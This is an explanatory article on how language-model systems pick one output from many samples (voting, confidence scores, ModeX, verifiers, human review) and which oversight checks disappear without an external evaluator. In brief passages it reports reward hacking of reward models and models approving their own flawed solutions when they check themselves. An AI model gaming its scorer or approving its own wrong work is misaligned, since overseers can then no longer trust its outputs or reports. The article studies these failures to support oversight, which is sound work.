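# What Oversight Is Lost When a Model Selects Its Own Outputs Without an External Evaluator

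## How a system chooses one output from many

A large language model is a program that continues text, and people use such models to answer questions, write code and plan tasks. Many systems built on them run the model several times for each request and return only one of the results. In some systems, a second program or a person judges the outputs. In others, the software picks the most frequent answer or the output the model rated most probable, and nothing outside the model assesses the result. This arrangement costs little and is easy to install, but it removes the check that an external evaluator would provide.

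### Why one request gives many outputs

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives an example: after the words "The study found that", a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Always picking the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, would in principle produce the same text every time, but that text tends to be dull and repetitive. Most systems therefore pick at random, weighted by the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens, with higher values making the probabilities more even.

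Each token depends on the ones before it, so one early pick can change the rest of the text. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of Scotland. Random picks alone might produce "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", "It is Edinburgh", or perhaps "Glasgow". The first two differ only in wording, but the third is a different answer, and any rule for choosing among outputs must handle both kinds of difference.

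Setting the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) does not fully remove the variation. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues sent a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The cause was the load on the server, which affects how many requests it processes in each batch. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and a different order can produce different rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the graphics chips as causes, and notes that in models that reason at length, a tiny rounding difference near the start can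 grow into a different chain of reasoning. Because running a request again may not reproduce the original outputs, an auditor who wants to know what a system chose from should ask for the stored ones.

A sample is one complete output drawn at random for a request. Systems may draw several because any single sample may be poor by chance. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) popularized this idea with the hypothesis that a hard problem usually has several lines of reasoning that lead to its one correct answer, while faulty lines are less likely to end at the same answer. The technique is now an off-the-shelf feature, and Red Hat's product documentation page *Improve model accuracy with inference-time scaling* describes two versions of it for any model behind a standard interface.

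### Three pipelines, one example

Wang and colleagues explain their method with a school word problem. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Nine eggs remain, so she earns $18 a day. Suppose a model answers five times and gets 18, 14, 18, 26 and 18. It can get 14 by pricing the seven eggs she uses instead of the nine she sells, and 26 by not subtracting the four eggs used for muffins.

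The first pipeline, self-selection, chooses among a model's samples using only the samples and the model's own probabilities. Its most common form is the majority vote, also known as self-consistency. A small program extracts the final answer from each sample (Wang and colleagues took the first number after the phrase "The answer is"), counts the answers and returns the most frequent one, even if its share is below half. Here 18 wins with three of five, and that share, 60%, is called the agreement. Only the final answers are counted, so a sample that reached 18 through two mistakes that cancel would count as much as a sound one. Wang and colleagues stress that the vote needs no further training, auxiliary model or human annotation. Other forms of self-selection rank samples by a confidence signal, a number computed from the model's own probabilities or statements and interpreted as the chance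 that an output is right.

In the second pipeline, a verifier, which is an automated evaluator outside the model, takes the request and each full sample as input and assesses whether the sample is correct. Systems usually use a verifier for best-of-N selection, in which they draw N samples, score each and return the one with the highest score. If the five samples score 0.90, 0.15, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.95, the system returns the fifth, and the answer is again 18. If the second sample had scored 0.97, the system would have returned 14, even though none of the other four samples gave that answer. The reason to use a verifier is that it can select an answer other than the most common one, but this is also the risk.

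Verifiers take several forms. Some are reward models, trained to score outputs numerically for quality or correctness. Others are judges, language models prompted to grade or compare outputs. One judge prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a step-by-step analysis and then a whole number from 1 to 10. For code the verifier may be a set of tests, and for mathematics a proof checker, both of which pass or fail a sample. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative verifiers, which make one pass over the sample and output a single number, from generative verifiers, which write a critique before giving a verdict. This distinction matters most for what record a verifier leaves and how much it costs to run.

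In the third pipeline, a person makes the decision. The reviewer may choose among all five samples, or may only approve or reject an answer that a vote or a verifier has already picked. A reviewer who sees only the answer "18" can't tell that two of the samples disagree with the rest, unless the interface also shows the level of agreement. In either case, the reviewer can redo the calculation, ask the customer what the question meant, or write an answer that none of the samples contains.

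| Pipeline | What it reads | How it settles the example | What the record can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | The five final answers | 18 has three of five | The samples, the count for each answer, agreement of 60% |
| Verifier | The request and each full sample | The fifth sample has the top score, 0.95 | The samples, a score or a pass for each, the verifier's version, sometimes a written critique |
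| Person | Whatever the interface displays, plus anything the reviewer looks up | The reviewer does the sum and approves 18 | The decision, who made it and when, and a reason if the form asks for one |

Real systems mix these methods. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes a 2025 passage in which Anthropic described experiments with its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They covered a majority vote, a learned scoring function and a second copy of Claude that checks the work. The second copy is hard to classify as inside or outside the model without a more precise definition of "outside the model".

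### What makes an evaluator external

An external evaluator is anything outside the generating model that scores or rejects its outputs. In most cases, an evaluator is external if its verdict could change while the model's samples and probabilities stay the same. The vote over the five duck-egg samples fails this test because the same samples always produce 18. A reward model with different training might score 26 above 18, and a reviewer who rereads the problem might reject 18, because both use information that the samples do not contain.

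Ties and proof checkers both seem to be awkward cases for the test. If the samples end in 18, 18, 14, 14 and 26, the software may toss a coin, so the winner can change while the samples stay the same. But the toss doesn't evaluate the answers, because it carries no information about eggs. A proof checker always gives the same result for the same proof, yet it still counts as external because it applies rules of logic that exist apart from the model, and an engineer could repair a faulty checker without changing the model or its samples. An engineer could also rewrite the counting rule of a vote, but no counting rule contains anything about whether a proof is valid.

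Auditors can run the test by replaying the selections with a new program that receives only the stored samples, the model's stored probabilities, and the rule for counting or ranking them. If the program reproduces every selection, apart from ties, the system had no external evaluator, whatever its components are called.

The hard case is a model prompted to judge its own samples. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) studies a search method built on this kind of self-verification. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which the model that solved the problem receives the problem and one solution, writes a step-by-step check and finishes with a yes or no. The probability it gives to "Yes" becomes the score, which the system can average over several checks. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues,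 2025) describes a shorter variant, P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is correct and takes the probability it gives to "True".

Self-judgment is mostly internal. The written check literally passes the test for an external evaluator, because a second run can give a different result on the same samples, but that variation is again the model's own randomness. On average, the verdict depends on the same learned parameters that produced the answer, so a model that tends to skip the muffins can answer 26 and then approve it. Self-judgment isn't entirely internal, because checking a sum is a different task from doing one, and a model may catch slips on a second reading that it made on the first.

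An evaluator also counts as external if it gets outside information through its prompt or training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes judges that receive a reference answer to grade against. Such a judge is external even if it is the same model that produced the outputs, because its verdict depends on the reference answer. Singhi and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of their solver to act as verifiers. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the example checks with the correct solutions in view, and the researchers kept only the checks whose verdict matched the known answer. The fine-tuned copies therefore contain information the solver never had. A copy that has no such training or reference answer and sees only the samples is still an internal evaluator.

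### Errors that scatter and errors that repeat

Whether the missing evaluator matters depends on the kind of error. Some errors vary by chance from one sample to the next. One sample drops a digit, another misreads a word, and a fresh draw would probably get it right. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the intuition behind voting is that incorrect reasoning paths are likely to be diverse and to lead to random errors. The duck-egg samples fit this pattern, since the two wrong answers differ from each other and neither wins the vote.

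A systematic error is one the model repeats across samples because of what it learned. If training had left the model with a strong tendency to ignore the second deduction, the five samples might have ended in 26, 26, 18, 26 and 26, and the vote would have returned 26 with 80% agreement. Drawing 500 samples instead of five would not help, since each answer's share settles near the probability the model assigns to it. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) describes real cases from a task in which models plan sequences of tool calls. The same wrong plan can win the vote in two independent runs, and many of these plans are well formed but contain a poor choice of tool or a broken link between steps. Tan and colleagues suggest that such errors come from common misconceptions in the training data or biases from supervised training, but they leave the question open.

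Their paper is about the extreme form, the self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that all the samples for a question share. To find these errors, Tan and colleagues drew 15 samples per question plus one greedy answer, and required all 16 to mean the same thing. Whether an error qualifies depends partly on the number of samples. A wrong answer that the model gives 90% of the time will appear in all of 5 samples about 59% of the time, but in all of 15 only about 21% of the time. The difference between random and systematic errors is therefore one of degree, and a count of self-consistent errors means little without the number of samples and the temperature used.

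Selection can also fail because none of the samples is correct. Candidate availability is whether a correct answer appears among the samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, use it to mark the limit of any method that only picks from the samples. Such a method can achieve a rescue, replacing a wrong selected answer with a right one, only if the right one is there. (Replacing a right answer with a wrong one is a regression.) If the samples had ended in 14, 26, 26, 14 and 26, a perfect verifier could usefully have rejected all five, but it could not have returned the correct answer, 18, which would have required new samples or a person to do the sum.

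Other authors call availability "coverage". *Correct but Unselectable* (2026) notes that it is a property of the pool and does not depend on the selector. *GRACE* (2026), which studies question answering over data tables, uses it to separate coverage failures, where no sample is correct, from selection failures, where the system passes over a correct one. Measuring availability requires an answer key, so an operator can measure it on a test set but not on live requests. It can also overstate a model's ability on multiple-choice questions, because 16 blind guesses among four options include the right one about 99% of the time.

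### The question and its three measures

The question is what an operator loses when a model's own samples and probabilities determine which output is chosen, and how much of that a verifier or reviewer would restore. Measuring accuracy alone is not enough to answer it, because two systems can be right equally often but differ greatly in how they fail and who discovers the failures.

One measure is bias, the tendency of a selector to favour some outputs for reasons unrelated to their correctness. A vote favours whatever the model produces most often. Verifiers and reviewers can also be biased, and their biases need measuring too. Another measure is the computing, waiting time and money each pipeline requires. All three pipelines generate the five samples. Voting adds almost no further work, a verifier has to read each of the five samples, and a human reviewer adds paid time and a queue.

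The remaining measure is the detectability of systematic errors, which is the share of the repeated errors a system returns that some signal in its records flags before anyone acts on them. The two runs of the duck-egg problem show why such errors are hard to detect. One log has 60% agreement on 18, the correct answer, and the other has 80% agreement on 26, which is wrong. An auditor who had only those percentages and sent the less certain case for review would query the correct answer and let the wrong one through.

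## Choosing by agreement or confidence, step by step

### Counting short answers

Many tasks end in a number, a letter or a name, and for these a builder can start with a majority vote. If m samples end in the answers a₁ to aₘ, Wang and colleagues return the answer a that maximizes

votes(a) = Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if sample i ended in a and 0 if it did not. In the duck-egg example, votes(18) is 3, and 14 and 26 get one vote each. The sum pools every line of reasoning that led to the same answer, so the vote estimates the model's most probable answer, which need not be the answer in its single most probable text. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

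Counting the votes is easy, and most of the work is getting answers that a program can compare. The extraction rule depends on the task. For commonsense questions, Wang and colleagues kept the whole string after "The answer is", not just the first number. Some samples never reach such a phrase, and most systems drop them, which changes the agreement. If the sample ending in 14 had broken off early, 18 would have three of four votes, or 75%, so the log needs to include the number of dropped samples.

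The next step is to normalize the answers by rewriting equivalent ones in the same form. Suppose five samples end in "18", "18.00", "$18", "26" and "26". A program that compares raw strings returns 26, although three samples agree on 18. Simple rules fix this case, but algebra is harder. To grade mathematics answers in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) had a language model decide whether two expressions were equal. It matched human labels on 95.5% of 200 answers. Anyone who uses a model this way to count votes should expect an occasional misplaced vote, though the model only decides whether two answers are the same, not which one is right.

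*From Correctness to Utility* (2026) describes a vote that breaks ties in favour of the answer that appeared first. An auditor can reproduce the tie-break exactly, as long as the log preserves the order of the samples.

Wang and colleagues note that the method needs answers from a fixed set, and the gains they report are on short questions. Byerly and Khashabi (2026) found in *Self-Consistency Falls Short!* that voting can lower accuracy on long documents, because the samples share a tendency to rely too much on certain positions in the text.

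### Finding the most typical text

Two good summaries of an article rarely match word for word, so in a plain vote every summary would get one vote. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) replaces the count of identical answers with a measure of similarity. Its method, mode extraction, looks for the largest group of similar texts and returns the most typical member.

The software first compares every pair of texts. It divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either, a ratio called Jaccard similarity. It repeats this for two-word and three-word sequences and adds the three ratios to get a score between 0 and 3. The texts then form a network, with the score Aᵢⱼ as the strength of the link between texts i and j. A text's degree is the sum of the strengths of its links.

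To look for a natural division in the network, the software assigns each text i a number fᵢ, choosing the numbers that minimize

Σ Aᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)², summed over all pairs

on the condition that the numbers add up to zero and their squares add up to one. Strongly linked texts get similar numbers, since a gap between them would make the sum large. The condition forces some numbers above zero and some below. Mathematicians call this list of numbers the Fiedler vector, and its signs divide the texts into two groups.

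That always produces a division, even where there is no real one, so the next step measures its conductance:

φ = (total link strength between the groups) / (the smaller of the two groups' summed degrees)

A φ near 0 means the groups are almost separate. If φ is below 0.8, the software keeps the group with more texts (or, if the groups are the same size, the one with more total link strength) and divides it again. Once φ reaches 0.8, the software stops and returns the remaining text with the highest degree.

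In an example with four one-line summaries, A and B share four of five distinct words, three of six two-word sequences and two of five three-word sequences, so their link is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.7.

| Text | Link to A | Link to B | Link to C | Link to D | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the council closed the old bridge" | – | 1.700 | 1.238 | 0.111 | 3.049 |
| B: "the council closed the bridge" | 1.700 | – | 0.625 | 0.125 | 2.450 |
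| C: "the council shut the old bridge" | 1.238 | 0.625 | – | 0.111 | 1.974 |
| D: "heavy rain flooded the town" | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.111 | – | 0.347 |

The Fiedler vector is about 0.29 for each of A, B and C and −0.87 for D, so dividing the texts by sign separates D from the rest. But all of D's links cross that division, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and φ is exactly 1. The software stops at once with all four texts still in the group and returns A. Any lone outlier stays in the group for the same reason, but its weak links barely affect which text is most central.

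This calculation leaves out each text's similarity to itself, as is usual for such networks, but Choi and Li's formula does not explicitly exclude it. Including it would add 3 to every degree and lower φ to about 0.10, and D would drop out first. A builder should check which convention the code follows.

The division matters more in larger pools. Suppose 16 summaries form a group of ten and a group of six, with links of 1.5 inside each group and 0.3 between them. Then φ is 18/63, or 0.29, and the software discards the six. But 0.8 is a permissive threshold. If the ten remaining texts are all equally similar, splitting them in half gives a φ of 0.56, and splitting the surviving five into two and three gives 0.75, so the software could keep cutting until three were left. An auditor therefore can't use the size of the final group as a measure of agreement.

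Word overlap is also a crude measure of meaning. "The council never closed the old bridge" contradicts A, but its link to A is 1.69, almost as strong as B's. "Officials shut the ageing crossing" means nearly the same as A, but its link to A is only 0.11.

Other researchers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, keep the largest cluster of embeddings and score each text by its average similarity to the rest, though they use the scores to build training data. Ontalvilla and colleagues return the text nearest the centre of the largest cluster. In their mathematics tests with 16 samples, skipping the clustering and taking the text nearest the centre of the whole pool lowered scores by 0.6 percentage points with one model and 2.6 with another. Most of the benefit seems to come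 from avoiding unusual texts rather than from finding distinct groups.

Embeddings don't always improve selection. When Choi and Li used sentence embeddings in ModeX, its accuracy on mathematics fell from 78.00% to 70.67%, about the level of a single sample. Embeddings usually come from a separate model, which an auditor would need in order to replay the selection. But that model only measures how similar the texts are, so it doesn't provide a second judgment of which one is correct.

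### What the centrality theorem proves

Choi and Li also offer a mathematical reason for returning the most central text. Let p be the probability distribution from which the model draws its texts. Their theorem states that a text's degree within its group is proportional to a kernel density estimate of p, which is a kind of smoothed histogram. The usual formula is

p̂(x) = (1/(N·h)) Σⱼ K((x − vⱼ)/h)

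where v₁ to v_N are the samples, K is a function that shrinks with distance, and h sets how quickly it shrinks. Each sample adds a lot to the estimate at nearby points and little at distant ones. A text's degree is also a sum over samples, with large terms for similar texts and small terms for different ones. If the similarity score takes the place of K, the two sums agree up to a constant, and the text with the highest degree is the one where the estimated density is greatest. A companion theorem covers the division. It states that if a region of low probability separates two kinds of text, the cut will run through that region as the number of samples grows without limit.

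The proof makes the substantial assumption that word overlap behaves like a kernel. The formula requires subtracting one text from another, which can't be done. A density estimate also normally gets sharper as samples accumulate, because the statistician reduces h, but ModeX has no equivalent setting. The degree measures something closer to a blurred version of p, the model's tendency to produce roughly these words.

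Even if the assumption holds perfectly, p is the model's own distribution, and the theorem does not involve correctness. If 70% of a model's summaries name the wrong bridge, p will probably peak at one of those summaries, and a better estimate of p will find it more reliably. Choi and Li acknowledge this risk.

### Reading the model's probabilities directly

The software can also skip the comparison between texts and use the probabilities that the model computed while writing. For a request x and an output of n tokens y₁ to yₙ, the simplest confidence signal is the average log-probability:

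AvgLogP = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

The software returns the sample with the highest value. Each extra token adds a negative number to the sum, so without dividing by n, long outputs would rarely be chosen. Some systems instead choose the sample with the lowest perplexity, exp(−AvgLogP), which gives the same result.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that this signal favours long outputs and outputs that never reach an answer. Many of the outputs without an answer repeat themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict, so its tokens have high probabilities.

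They propose self-certainty, which takes into account the tokens the model did not pick as well as the ones it did. With a vocabulary of V tokens,

self-certainty = −(1/(n·V)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · p(j | x, earlier tokens))

where i runs over the positions in the output and j over the vocabulary. The formula measures how far each step's probabilities are from an even spread (it is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution). If every token is equally likely, V·p is 1 everywhere and the score is 0.

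A toy vocabulary of four tokens shows how self-certainty differs from the average log-probability. Suppose the model picks a token with probability 0.7. If the other three have 0.1 each, the step scores 0.43. If they have 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, it scores 1.32, because the model gives two of them almost no probability. The log-probability of the chosen token is the same in both cases. Self-certainty thus depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens. To compute it, the builder must also be able to read the model's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every step.

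On MATH, a set of competition problems, picking the answer with the highest self-certainty from eight samples per problem gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 54.63% accuracy, compared with 49.08% for taking the first usable answer. A plain vote reached 58.60%, so on tasks with short answers Kang and colleagues use self-certainty to adjust a vote rather than replace it.

In a confidence-weighted vote, each sample's vote counts in proportion to its confidence signal. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, give the general form, which returns the answer that maximizes

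Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a) · cᵢ

where cᵢ is the weight of sample i. If all the weights are equal, this is a plain vote. In one version, known as CISC, the weights come from P(True), the model's own probability that its answer is correct, after a rescaling step. Wang and colleagues tried the probability of the whole output as the weight. Without dividing by length, accuracy on GSM8K was 59.9%. With the division it was 74.1%, almost the same as a plain vote, because the model gave its outputs such similar probabilities that the weights hardly differed.

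Kang and colleagues avoid the question of scale by using ranks. They rank the N samples from most to least confident and give the sample at rank r (N − r + 1)^p votes. At p = 0 every sample has one vote, and when p is large enough the most confident sample's answer wins regardless of the others. Suppose that in the duck-egg example the sample ending in 14 ranks first, the one ending in 26 second, and the three ending in 18 last. At p = 1, the answer 14 gets 5 votes, 26 gets 4, and 18 wins with 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. At p = 2, the wrong answer 14 wins with 25 votes, while 26 gets 16 and 18 gets 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Only p differs between the two cases, so an auditor needs to know its value, who chose it and on what data. Whether weighting improves on a plain vote depends on how well confidence tracks correctness.

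### How ModeX compares with a reward model

Choi and Li tested selection rules on two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the first 300 problems of Math-500, a set of competition problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Every rule except the single sample chose among 16 samples.

| Selection rule | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample (average of 16 runs) | 70.98 | 38.75 |
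| "Self-certainty" | 67.00 | 27.33 |
| Judge | 74.67 | 38.67 |
| Lowest perplexity | 78.00 | 48.00 |
| ModeX-Lite | 75.33 | 45.33 |
| ModeX | 78.00 | 49.33 |
| Reward model | 82.00 | 63.00 |

Without any outside evaluator, ModeX gained 7 points over a single sample with Qwen and more than 10 with Llama. That is 64% of the reward model's gain for Qwen but only 44% for Llama, the weaker model on this test. The reward model led ModeX by 4 points with Qwen and nearly 14 with Llama. Two models aren't enough to establish a pattern, but they show that the accuracy lost by leaving out an evaluator can vary greatly between models.

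The low self-certainty scores in the ModeX table are weak evidence against self-certainty. They are below a single sample for both models, whereas Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty beat a single sample on every dataset they reported. Choi and Li describe their version as choosing the output with the lowest negative log-likelihood, which is not Kang and colleagues' formula. Averaged over tokens, it would be the same rule as lowest perplexity, yet the self-certainty and perplexity rows differ by 11 points for Qwen and more than 20 for Llama. When Ontalvilla and colleagues ran Kang and colleagues' released code on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 52.77% to 54.95% with 16 samples but fell to 51.65% with 256, so self-certainty also has problems.

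The perplexity row is also suspicious because, for Qwen, its scores match ModeX's to two decimal places on mathematics and on all four measures of summary quality. Two different rules could match this closely only if they chose nearly the same texts throughout, but their scores on a coding test differ, so a copying error seems more likely. An appendix repeats the ModeX figures, which suggests that the perplexity row is the wrong one but doesn't prove it. The Llama rows do not match. There, ModeX beats lowest perplexity by 1.33 points, or four problems out of 300, so building and dividing networks barely improved on the simplest confidence signal on this test.

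Choi and Li also leave out the most obvious comparison for Math-500, a plain vote, which would work because the problems have short final answers. In the Llama experiment by Ontalvilla and colleagues, a plain vote over 16 samples reached 67.32%, while their embedding method, applied to the full texts, reached 61.92%. That experiment didn't test ModeX, but it suggests that a builder who can extract short answers should count them and use text similarity only for outputs that have none.

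ModeX is intended for summaries and code, where the evidence is harder to interpret. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, it raised Qwen's pass rate from 69.89% to 75.61%, but Choi and Li had no suitable reward model for code to compare it with. On news summaries, ModeX scored slightly higher than the reward model on ROUGE-1 (34.28 against 33.46). ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a rule that selects by shared words may have an advantage that a reader wouldn't notice.

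Speed is the other selling point. Choi and Li measured the time per article for news summaries with Qwen:

| Method | Seconds per article |
|---|---|
| Single sample | 5.5 |
| ModeX-Lite, 4 samples | 7.2 |
| ModeX-Lite, 16 samples | 9.1 |
| Judge | 10.7 |
| Reward model | 11.1 |

These times are for ModeX-Lite, a faster variant that compares the unfinished texts every 100 tokens and abandons the less typical ones. The 78.00% on Math-500 is the full version's score, and ModeX-Lite, which took 9.1 seconds, scored 75.33% there. Part of its two-second advantage over the reward model may come from abandoning texts early rather than from doing without an evaluator. Auditors also can't check whether an abandoned text would have been correct, because it has no ending.

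### The case for doing without an evaluator

The strongest practical argument for choosing by agreement or confidence is that it requires no extra model to be trained. Kang and colleagues point out that a reward model often needs about as many parameters as the model it scores, and that it can become unreliable on inputs unlike its training data. A team working in a new field may have no labelled examples for training a reward model, but it can use a vote or ModeX immediately.

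Reward models are also open to reward hacking. The more samples a system draws, the more likely it is to find one that scores highly because of a flaw in the scorer. Voting has no scorer to exploit, since one odd sample adds only one vote. This protection applies only to selection, not to training a model to win its own votes.

Selection takes little time once the samples exist. When Jiang and colleagues built training data from 64 samples per input, comparing embeddings took between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent of the time the model needed to evaluate its own outputs.

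### What developers have disclosed

Developers have published little about how their products choose among parallel samples, and some of it concerns tests. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with a learned scoring model and computing power equivalent to 256 samples. Accuracy kept improving beyond the limits of a majority vote. The released model did not include parallel sampling.

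Safety tests have also used voting. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that one developer reported its multiple-choice questions on biological risk as "consensus@32", which normally means the most frequent answer among 32 samples. Such a score measures the model combined with the vote, which is a different system from a product that returns a single sample.

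The Chinese developer Moonshot briefly describes an optional "Heavy Mode" for its model Kimi K2 Thinking. According to the model's page in NVIDIA's documentation, *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, this mode runs eight attempts in parallel and then "reflectively aggregates" them into a final result. That wording suggests that a model reads the attempts and writes a new answer, which may not match any of the eight. If so, an auditor could not reproduce the result by counting votes or ranking probabilities, and would also need the text of the aggregation step.

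## Which checks disappear without an external evaluator

Besides choosing among samples, an evaluator can reject all of them, enforce rules unrelated to correctness, and record the reason for its decision. If a builder replaces it with a vote, the system still returns one output per request and so looks complete, but the other functions can disappear without anyone deciding to drop them. The table lists seven checks an evaluator can provide and how self-selection affects each.

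| Check | Effect of self-selection | What may remain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A standard of correctness from outside the model | Removes it | Tests before release, for the questions they cover |
| Errors that differ from the model's | Removes it | Corrections from users |
| The power to reject every sample | Weakens it | Output filters, for the content they screen |
| A separate criterion for harm or policy | Removes it from the choice | Input and output filters, safety tests before release |
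| A recorded score or reason | Weakens it: the counts stay, the reasons go | Logs from filters and tests |
| A part people can correct without retraining the model | Weakens it | Prompts and filters |
| A signal that shifts when inputs change | Weakens it | Monitoring of requests and outcomes |

### An outside standard and different errors

Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malware. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected almost 200,000 answers from five recent models and looked up the packages in PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions referred to packages that didn't exist.

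If a model repeats an invented package name in most of its samples, a majority vote will return it. A registry lookup catches the error because, as *Names Can Hurt* (2026) points out, a "not found" reply proves that the registry has no package by that name. The samples don't contain that information, so self-selection removes the check entirely. However, a lookup shows only that a package exists, not that it is safe. At least 23 of the names in Churilov's study had once hosted malware that the registries later removed.

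Asking a second language model would help only if it made different errors from the first. With package names, the two may often make the same errors, since all five models invented the same 104 names.

The case for a second model is stronger in mathematics. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, altered school and competition problems, often so that the obvious method no longer worked. In one problem, a woman earns $4 each time she mows the lawn after the first four times. The obvious formula counts every mowing, so its answer is $16 too high. When the model that wrote the solutions checked them, it copied out the condition word for word and then marked the formula as matching it. In 83% of 41 such checks, the model discussed the altered condition and still approved the solution that misused it.

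Agrawal and colleagues then gave the same samples, with the same prompt and decision rule, to a different model, gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy rose by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points over a majority vote on three sets of problems, whereas it fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points when the original models checked their own samples. But gpt-oss-120b is far larger than the models it checked and was trained to reason step by step, so the gain may come from its greater ability rather than from the fact that it makes different errors.

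Tests of models that read images and screens provide evidence that using a different model as a check helps in itself. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) found that comparing GPT-6.1's output with that of a second, cheaper model exposed 61% of its misses, while a second run of GPT-6.1 exposed 17%. The cheaper model also raised more alarms overall, which accounts for some of the gap. Each additional model helps less, because different models share errors too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that a panel of ten language-model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

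### Refusing every sample and enforcing other rules

A vote among a model's samples selects an answer even when every sample is wrong, whereas an external evaluator can reject them all. *Solver Agent* (2026) describes a system for physics calculations that withholds its answer until the whole solution passes review. Any later change to the solution cancels the approval.

A builder can use a vote to reject some outputs by returning nothing when agreement between samples falls below a threshold. This stops many errors that vary between samples, but an error that the model repeats in every sample passes any threshold.

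A model can reject its own outputs, but rejecting the right ones is harder. In *QED* (2026), a system for writing mathematical proofs, the prover and verifier ran on the same model in separate sessions, and the verifier accepted only 17 of 214 candidate proofs. Google's mathematics agent Aletheia also filters its own output. InfoQ (2026) reports that it gave up or ran out of time on four of ten unpublished research problems, and that experts judged its solutions to the other six publishable after minor revisions. Aletheia was much less reliable on about 700 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It offered 212 solutions, and *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that mathematicians could grade 200 of them and found 137 wrong, all of which Aletheia's own filter had failed to reject.

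Harm and policy compliance need separate checks, because the most common answer can still break a rule. If a bank's assistant samples five answers and four recommend a fund that the customer's account rules exclude, a majority vote returns that recommendation with 80% agreement. *FinVerify* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents that do financial work, tests claims against explicit policies. Its final gate accepts a claim only if every required check passes, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and abstains if a check cannot finish.

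When a model selects its own output, this criterion no longer affects the choice, but any filter on the finished output still applies. Such a filter is an external evaluator, though only for the content it screens. If the builder puts it before the vote, it can discard the four bad samples and let the fifth through, whereas after the vote it can block the fund recommendation but has no other answer to return.

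### Reasons, repairs and warnings

The log of a vote is exact, and an auditor can replay it, but the only reason it records for 26 beating 18 is that more samples supported it. When the gate in *FinVerify* rejects a claim, it returns the supporting evidence and the policy that the claim violated, so an auditor who later disagrees can find the step that went wrong.

A recorded reason can be unreliable. Agrawal and colleagues had their checker label each faulty solution with a type of failure. On the school problems, it correctly labelled 75.6% of the answers produced by the obvious but wrong method as misreadings of the problem. But it gave the same label to 55.7% of the other wrong answers, so the label is weak evidence of the cause. The checker was also less accurate on all three sets of problems when it used the structured form that produced the labels than when it reasoned freely.

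People can also repair an evaluator without changing the generating model. *HALLMARK* (2026) studies tools that look up citations in several databases to find fabricated ones. A rule that flagged a citation if any database lacked it wrongly flagged 72.9% of genuine citations. Flagging only citations missing from every database cut this to 4.9%, with the same model and lookups. The new rule missed more fabrications, but a further check for contradictory details caught them. The percentages come from a simplified matching program, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

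An operator who relies on a vote has fewer ways to fix errors. Changing the prompt might stop the duck-egg model from skipping the second deduction, and a better extraction rule can fix misplaced votes. But no counting rule can favor 18 over 26 for being correct. If prompts don't help, the operator has to retrain the model, replace it or add an evaluator.

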